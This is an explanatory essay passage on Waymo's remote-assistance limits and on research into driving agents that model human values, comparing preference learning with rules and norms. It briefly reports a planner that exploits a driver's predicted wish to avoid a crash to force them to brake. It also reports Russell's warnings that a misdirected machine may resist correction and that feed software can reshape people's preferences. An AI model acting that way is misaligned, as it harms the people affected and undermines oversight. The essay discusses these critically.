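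Markey asked seven companies how often their cars needed help, and all seven refused to say. Waymo argued that the number of requests for help would be a poor measure of its software, because the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies.

Waymo's staffing figures put an upper limit on how much remote help its cars can get. In February 2026, it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. Each week, those cars drove more than 4 million miles and carried passengers on more than 400,000 trips. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide about 42 million seconds of attention a week, which is at most 11 seconds per mile, or less than two minutes per trip. The true figure must be lower, since agents aren't busy every second and some deal with collisions and towing. Remote staff therefore can't be guiding the cars through ordinary traffic, though they could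 still be helping on many trips.

Remote staff also probably contribute little directly to the low crash rate. When a pedestrian steps off the kerb, the car has about a second to respond, but a request for help takes several. Remote staff matter more when the car has time to wait but its software can't interpret the scene, as with the school bus in January. In these situations, the company relies partly on human understanding that the software lacks.

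There is very little public evidence of how good the agents' answers are. Waymo hired TÜV SÜD, a certification company, to audit the programme in 2025. The auditors confirmed that its policies and practices followed industry guidelines, but Waymo's description of the audit includes no error rate.

Markey's office raised two possible explanations for the wrong answer about the school bus, but neither seems likely. One was that the agent might not have had a US driver's licence. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold local licences, but this agent was in Michigan. The other was that a slow connection might have shown the agent outdated information. The typical delay from Waymo's American centres is about 0.15 seconds each way, and the bus still had its stop arms out when the car drove off.

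The incident also shows the limits of the car's ability to reject dangerous advice, a safeguard that every company in the inquiry described. If an agent suggests a path that would hit a cyclist, the software can detect the cyclist and refuse. But the Waymo in Austin asked about the bus because it couldn't answer the question itself, so it had little basis for rejecting the reply. It could have waited for the arms to fold away whatever the reply, or asked a second person. Either would have delayed a few cars behind it, at least when the bus turned out not to be loading.

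Remote help can also run short when many cars need it at once. SFist reported that Waymos were requesting human confirmation at intersections during the San Francisco power cut in December 2025. Two months later, Waymo had roughly one agent for every 43 cars, so if a whole city's fleet needs help at the same moment, most of the cars will have to wait.

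## What does driving show about AI agents that take account of human values?

A value-aware agent is an AI agent that represents what people care about and uses this to make choices. Driving offers some evidence about such agents, because researchers have built planners with and without models of what people want. It also shows how easy it is to confuse three abilities: predicting what a person will do, representing what the person wants, and giving those wants some weight in decisions. A planner can have any one of these without the others.

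### Using a driver's wishes against the driver

Sadigh and colleagues built a planner that predicts what other drivers will prefer to do. When it needs a gap, it pulls in front of another driver because it predicts that the driver would rather brake than crash. The planner's score gives no weight to the driver's wish to keep moving normally, so it uses its prediction to make the driver give way.

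Some planners predict what people will do, or protect their interests, without modeling what they want. A neural network trained on recorded driving can learn that drivers brake when a car merges. A car that follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) protects everyone's interest in not being hit.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, point out that selfishness was harmless while planners simply kept out of people's way. It became a problem once planners could predict how people would react, because the cars started to cut people off. Their remedy is to add a courtesy term to the cost that the planner tries to minimise:

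total cost = car's own cost + λ × max(0, driver's cost − driver's baseline cost)

The baseline is the inconvenience the driver would have faced if the car had behaved differently, and λ is the weight on any inconvenience beyond that. The car gets no credit for leaving the driver better off than the baseline. Sun and colleagues justify this with the psychological finding that losses matter more to people than equal gains.

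Here is a merge with invented costs:

| Car's plan | Car's own cost | Extra cost to the driver | Total if λ = 0 | Total if λ = 0.5 | Total if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge close in front | 1.0 | 1.0 | **1.0** | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Merge with a larger gap | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | **1.35** | 1.8 |
| Wait for the driver to pass | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | **1.5** |

The planner has the same information about the driver in all three cases. Only the weight changes, and the car goes from cutting in to leaving room to waiting. Sun and colleagues similarly found in simulation that as they raised λ, the car left a larger gap and the driver braked less. When the driver was going slightly faster, a courteous car merged behind instead.

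### Inconvenient compared with what?

The baseline matters as much as the weight. Sun and colleagues considered three: the car isn't there, the car does everything it can to help the driver, or the car carries on as before. In one simulation, a driver wanted to turn right as the car approached from the driver's left. Under the third baseline, the driver would have had to slow down anyway, so the car could go first without being discourteous. Under the other two, the car slowed down and let the driver turn.

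Whether the car should go first or wait depends on who has priority. Most people would expect it to go first if the driver is coming out of a side road with a give-way sign, but to wait if the driver is coming from the right at an unmarked junction where traffic from the right has priority. A planner could know both people's wishes perfectly and still need the traffic rules to work out what counts as an imposition.

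Sun and colleagues also tested whether human drivers are courteous. They took 153 lane changes recorded on a Californian motorway, learned the weights of a cost function from 100 of them, and predicted the other 53. The predicted paths were closer to the drivers' actual paths when the function included the courtesy term. But the recordings would look the same if drivers left large gaps out of caution rather than consideration. The team also doubts that a car should simply copy how courteous people are.

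Giving too much weight to other people can also cause problems. In *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, the car maximised α times its own reward plus (1 − α) times the human driver's. It failed to reach its lane in 52% of trials when α was zero, compared with 2% when α was 0.6 and 7% when α was 1. With α at zero, the car's objective favoured neither lane once the driver had merged, so the car wandered between them. Participants rated this version the least considerate of the six.

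The study ran only about 50 trials at each setting, so the difference between 2% and 7% is about three trials. It also changed two things at once, because the planner used α both to predict the driver and to weigh the driver's goal. In the selfish car, the planner wrongly predicted that the driver would help. The car's worse results may have come from that prediction rather than from its selfishness.

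A car also has to balance its passenger's interests against everyone else's. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) calls a system directly aligned if it serves its operator's goals and socially aligned if it serves society's, including those of the people its actions affect. Sadigh describes simulations in which some autonomous cars took longer routes to relieve congestion. Average delay was a quarter of that in the worst case with selfish routing, though comparing against the worst case makes the result look better. Some passengers have to take the longer routes, and one of Sadigh's proposals is to charge different prices for different routes.

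### The case for learning what people want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has made the best-known argument that safe AI depends on learning human preferences. Russell sets out three principles in the 2019 book *Human Compatible* and restates them in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain what they are, and it should learn about them from human behaviour. Russell argues that people can rarely specify an objective completely and correctly, and that a capable machine pursuing a wrong one may resist correction.

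Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already expressed the idea as a game between a human and a robot. On each turn, both see the current situation s and choose actions, a for the human and b for the robot. Both then receive the same reward:

R(s, a, b; θ)

Here θ describes what the human cares about. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each value θ might have. The human's and robot's actions together determine how likely each next situation is, and later rewards count for less. Because the reward is shared, the robot does well only by giving the human what the human wants, so it has a reason to learn what that is. The robot helps satisfy the human's desires without adopting them as its own. For example, if it learns that someone wants coffee, it should make coffee for that person.

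Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting this way is not always the best way to teach a robot. In their example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips. A robot with no prior idea of these values would conclude that the person strongly prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 0.04 less than two paperclips, a robot that interprets that choice as a signal makes 50 of each, worth 50.

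People on the road also give hints about what they want. A pedestrian who puts one foot in the road is partly showing drivers that they want to cross. Being unsure what people want also makes a robot easier to control. Russell notes that, under certain assumptions, such a robot has no incentive to stop people from switching it off.

The game describes a car and its passenger fairly well. If the passenger complains about a fast corner, the car learns something about θ. The game describes the car and a driver in the next lane much less well, because the two don't share a reward and what saves the passenger time may delay the driver. Russell acknowledges that how a machine should decide between people with different interests is an open problem.

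### The case for rules and duties

Other researchers think that agents need agreed rules more than knowledge of minds. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social role and are negotiated by the people affected. One of their reasons is that preferences change with time and context. Another is that a record of what people prefer doesn't show which preferences are acceptable. For example, some drivers would like everybody else to get out of their way, and a record of that preference wouldn't show that it is unreasonable.

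*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) proposes the law as one source of such standards. In a democracy, laws ideally come from a publicly accountable process, whereas AI companies mostly write their systems' principles themselves. The paper describes obeying the law as a "lower bound" on good behaviour, to be combined with other methods. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises a related proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues, under which an AI agent would refuse to break the law even when doing so would serve the person it works for. For example, a car would refuse to speed for a passenger who was late for a flight.

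Crosswalks provide some of the best evidence for this side. Suppose stopping for a pedestrian would delay a robotaxi's passenger and the drivers of two cars behind it by 6 seconds each, while driving on would make the pedestrian wait another 10 seconds. A planner that gave everyone's time equal weight would drive on, because stopping would cause 18 seconds of delay in total. The busier the road, the longer the pedestrian would have to wait. The duty to yield prevents this by requiring the car to stop even when stopping causes more total delay.

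The Waymos that drove past school buses in autumn 2025 are further evidence. Their software was already predicting other road users' intentions, and Waymo responded by correcting which of two rules took priority. Rules are also easier to enforce, because a police officer can see whether a car stopped but not whether its software gave enough weight to a child's wishes.

Someone who favours learning preferences could reply that the crosswalk calculation leaves out most of what people want. Pedestrians want to be safe and to know that cars will stop, and most drivers want the same when they are on foot. A car that had learned this would stop. That may be true, but the car would first have to learn these preferences reliably, whereas an engineer can program it to stop now.

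The case for using human preferences is stronger when the rules don't cover a situation, as in a traffic jam, or when they conflict, as when a delivery truck blocks the lane. The theory-of-mind learner that Swamy and colleagues tested also needed much less data to learn to merge. Defenders of rules can answer that other planners have learned to merge without inferring anyone's goals. Kolt and colleagues add that judges often face gaps in the law, and that AI systems could borrow their methods, such as comparing a new case with earlier ones or asking what a rule is for. But to work out what a rule is for, a system needs some of the knowledge of human purposes that rules were supposed to make unnecessary.

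A car could also pick up unwritten rules by watching traffic. *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving* (2018) proposes that if all the human drivers nearby are consistently doing something, the car should probably do it too. A car that didn't know to pull over for an ambulance could copy the drivers around it. Copying requires neither a theory of mind nor a written rule, but it fails when the other drivers are wrong. In January 2026, five human drivers in Austin passed the same loading school bus that the Waymo passed.

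### Teaching norms to an agent

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared telling an agent to infer intentions with telling it which norms to follow. In the experiment, 96 people played a computer game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same crossing point. Players could change only their speed. Each started with 50 points, lost points for speeding up or slowing down, and gained 50 for crossing first. In a collision, both lost all their points, and the pedestrian was fined a further 150 and the vehicle 100.

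The team compared good and bad outcomes across 3,456 games and identified three norms:

- **Predictability.** In good games, it becomes clear early on who will go first. The team measured this by the entropy of the predicted outcome, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 when one outcome is certain and about 1.6 when going first, going second and colliding are equally likely.
- **Value alignment.** One player claims priority and the other yields. The team estimated each player's social value orientation from their movements, and in good games the two angles added up to about 90°.
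- **Advantage awareness.** The player who is closer or faster usually goes first.

The researchers then gave a language model one of four sets of instructions. Because the model was too slow to play in real time, they trained small networks to copy its decisions. Another 24 people each played 72 games against these networks, but were not told that all their opponents would be networks. The averages below are approximate, and most are calculated from the ratios that Yang and colleagues report.

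| Agent's instructions | Agent's score | Human partner's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the game only | 21 | 10 | 31 |
| Infer the other player's intention, then act | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Put avoiding collisions first | 47 | 60 | 107 |
| Follow the three norms | 52 | 68 | 120 |
| Two humans playing each other | 42 | 42 | 84 |

The agent that inferred intentions scored almost as high as the one that followed the norms, but its human partners scored less than half as much. This fits the distinction between knowing what someone wants and giving it weight in decisions. Inferring intentions still helped a lot compared with the bare description, although it hadn't significantly reduced collision risk in an earlier test with replayed human movements.

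The cautious agent also beat pairs of humans by a wide margin. The best possible total was 150 and a collision brought it down to −250, so the scores depended heavily on avoiding collisions. The norms improved on simple caution by only 12%.

Yang and colleagues also trained networks to imitate the human players, but none matched the norm-following agent when the agents played each other. The network trained only on the smoothest games did worse than the others, apparently because those games included no examples of players recovering from a bad start. Human driving data worked better as an anchor for self-play, where the policy could also learn from its own mistakes.

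These norms describe how people coordinate, which is not always how they should. The agent had instructions to be somewhat more assertive as the vehicle and more careful as the pedestrian, because the pedestrian had more to lose. Real pedestrians often defer to cars for the same reason, and crosswalk laws exist partly to stop drivers from taking advantage of that deference. "Value alignment" in this study also means only that one side yields, so by this measure the result would be just as good if the pedestrian always yielded.

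### Norms that nobody mentions

In the game, the researchers told the agent which norms to follow. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models follow norms that nobody has mentioned. Its 550 simulated scenes cover 11 everyday tasks, such as collecting a parcel where people are queuing or reaching a bin across the road. The model can achieve each goal either politely or rudely.

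Three leading models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, reached the goal in 67% of trials but followed the norm in only 25%. A general reminder, such as "Please follow traffic rules", raised compliance to 44%, and stating the exact rule raised it to 64%. Stating the rule increased how often the models stayed out of private bedrooms from 1% to 71%, but increased how often they used the crosswalk only from 37% to 39%.

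The models mostly seemed to have learned the norms but failed to detect when they applied. Giving Gemini 3 Pro five general norms from a database raised compliance only from 22% to 25%. Describing the relevant parts of the scene raised it to 67%, almost as much as stating the rule did. But some descriptions included hints, such as an instruction in the bedroom task to consider whether to go in.

As the instructions became more explicit, the models overlooked the norm less often, but they more often sacrificed the goal to the norm or the norm to the goal. Such trade-offs rose from 7% of trials to 22%. A written rule therefore solves only part of the problem, since an agent also has to recognise when the rule applies and reconcile it with its other goals. The Waymo that needed help to tell whether a school bus had active signals had difficulty recognising whether the rule applied. Zhao and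 colleagues caution that their scenes are synthetic and that their norms don't hold in every culture.

### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

Driving is an unusually easy setting for a value-aware agent. Most people on the road want to arrive quickly and safely, and a planner can express much of this in seconds of delay and risk of injury. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that learning a reward function suits only narrow tasks like this, where people are willing to trade their values against one another. A family deciding whether a frail parent should move into a care home may be unwilling to say how much safety a year of independence is worth. An agent that inferred such a trade-off from their behaviour might attribute to them a preference they don't have.

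Driving also has detailed written rules, and a car is in only one place at a time, so it is usually clear whose rules apply. Kolt and colleagues point out that for an AI agent working online, the relevant law might be that of the place where the user, the developer, the servers or the people affected are. Many decisions that matter to people, such as how honest to be with a grieving friend, have no written rules. Cars also don't make or enforce the traffic code, but *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that agents far more capable than humans might come to make and enforce laws themselves, and that laws written for humans may not suit them.

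The results of driving are also visible. Whether a car hits someone is usually clear within seconds, and cameras record it. Even so, Zheng and colleagues find that engineers can often give formal guarantees about physical hazards but rely mostly on testing when the system has to interpret what a scene means. If an AI system advises someone to leave a job, it may take years to learn whether the advice was good, and nobody will see how the other choice would have turned out.

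Driving is also repetitive. Waymo's cars have driven enough miles for the company to find mistakes that occur once in a million miles and correct them across the fleet. A government that uses AI to help redesign its pension system will probably do so once in a generation, without many similar cases to learn from.

Finally, a car has little influence over what people want. A driver who brakes for a merging robotaxi still wants to get home. Russell warns that software that selects social media posts can change people's preferences to make their clicks easier to predict. If an agent can change what people want, their satisfaction is no longer good evidence that it served them well.
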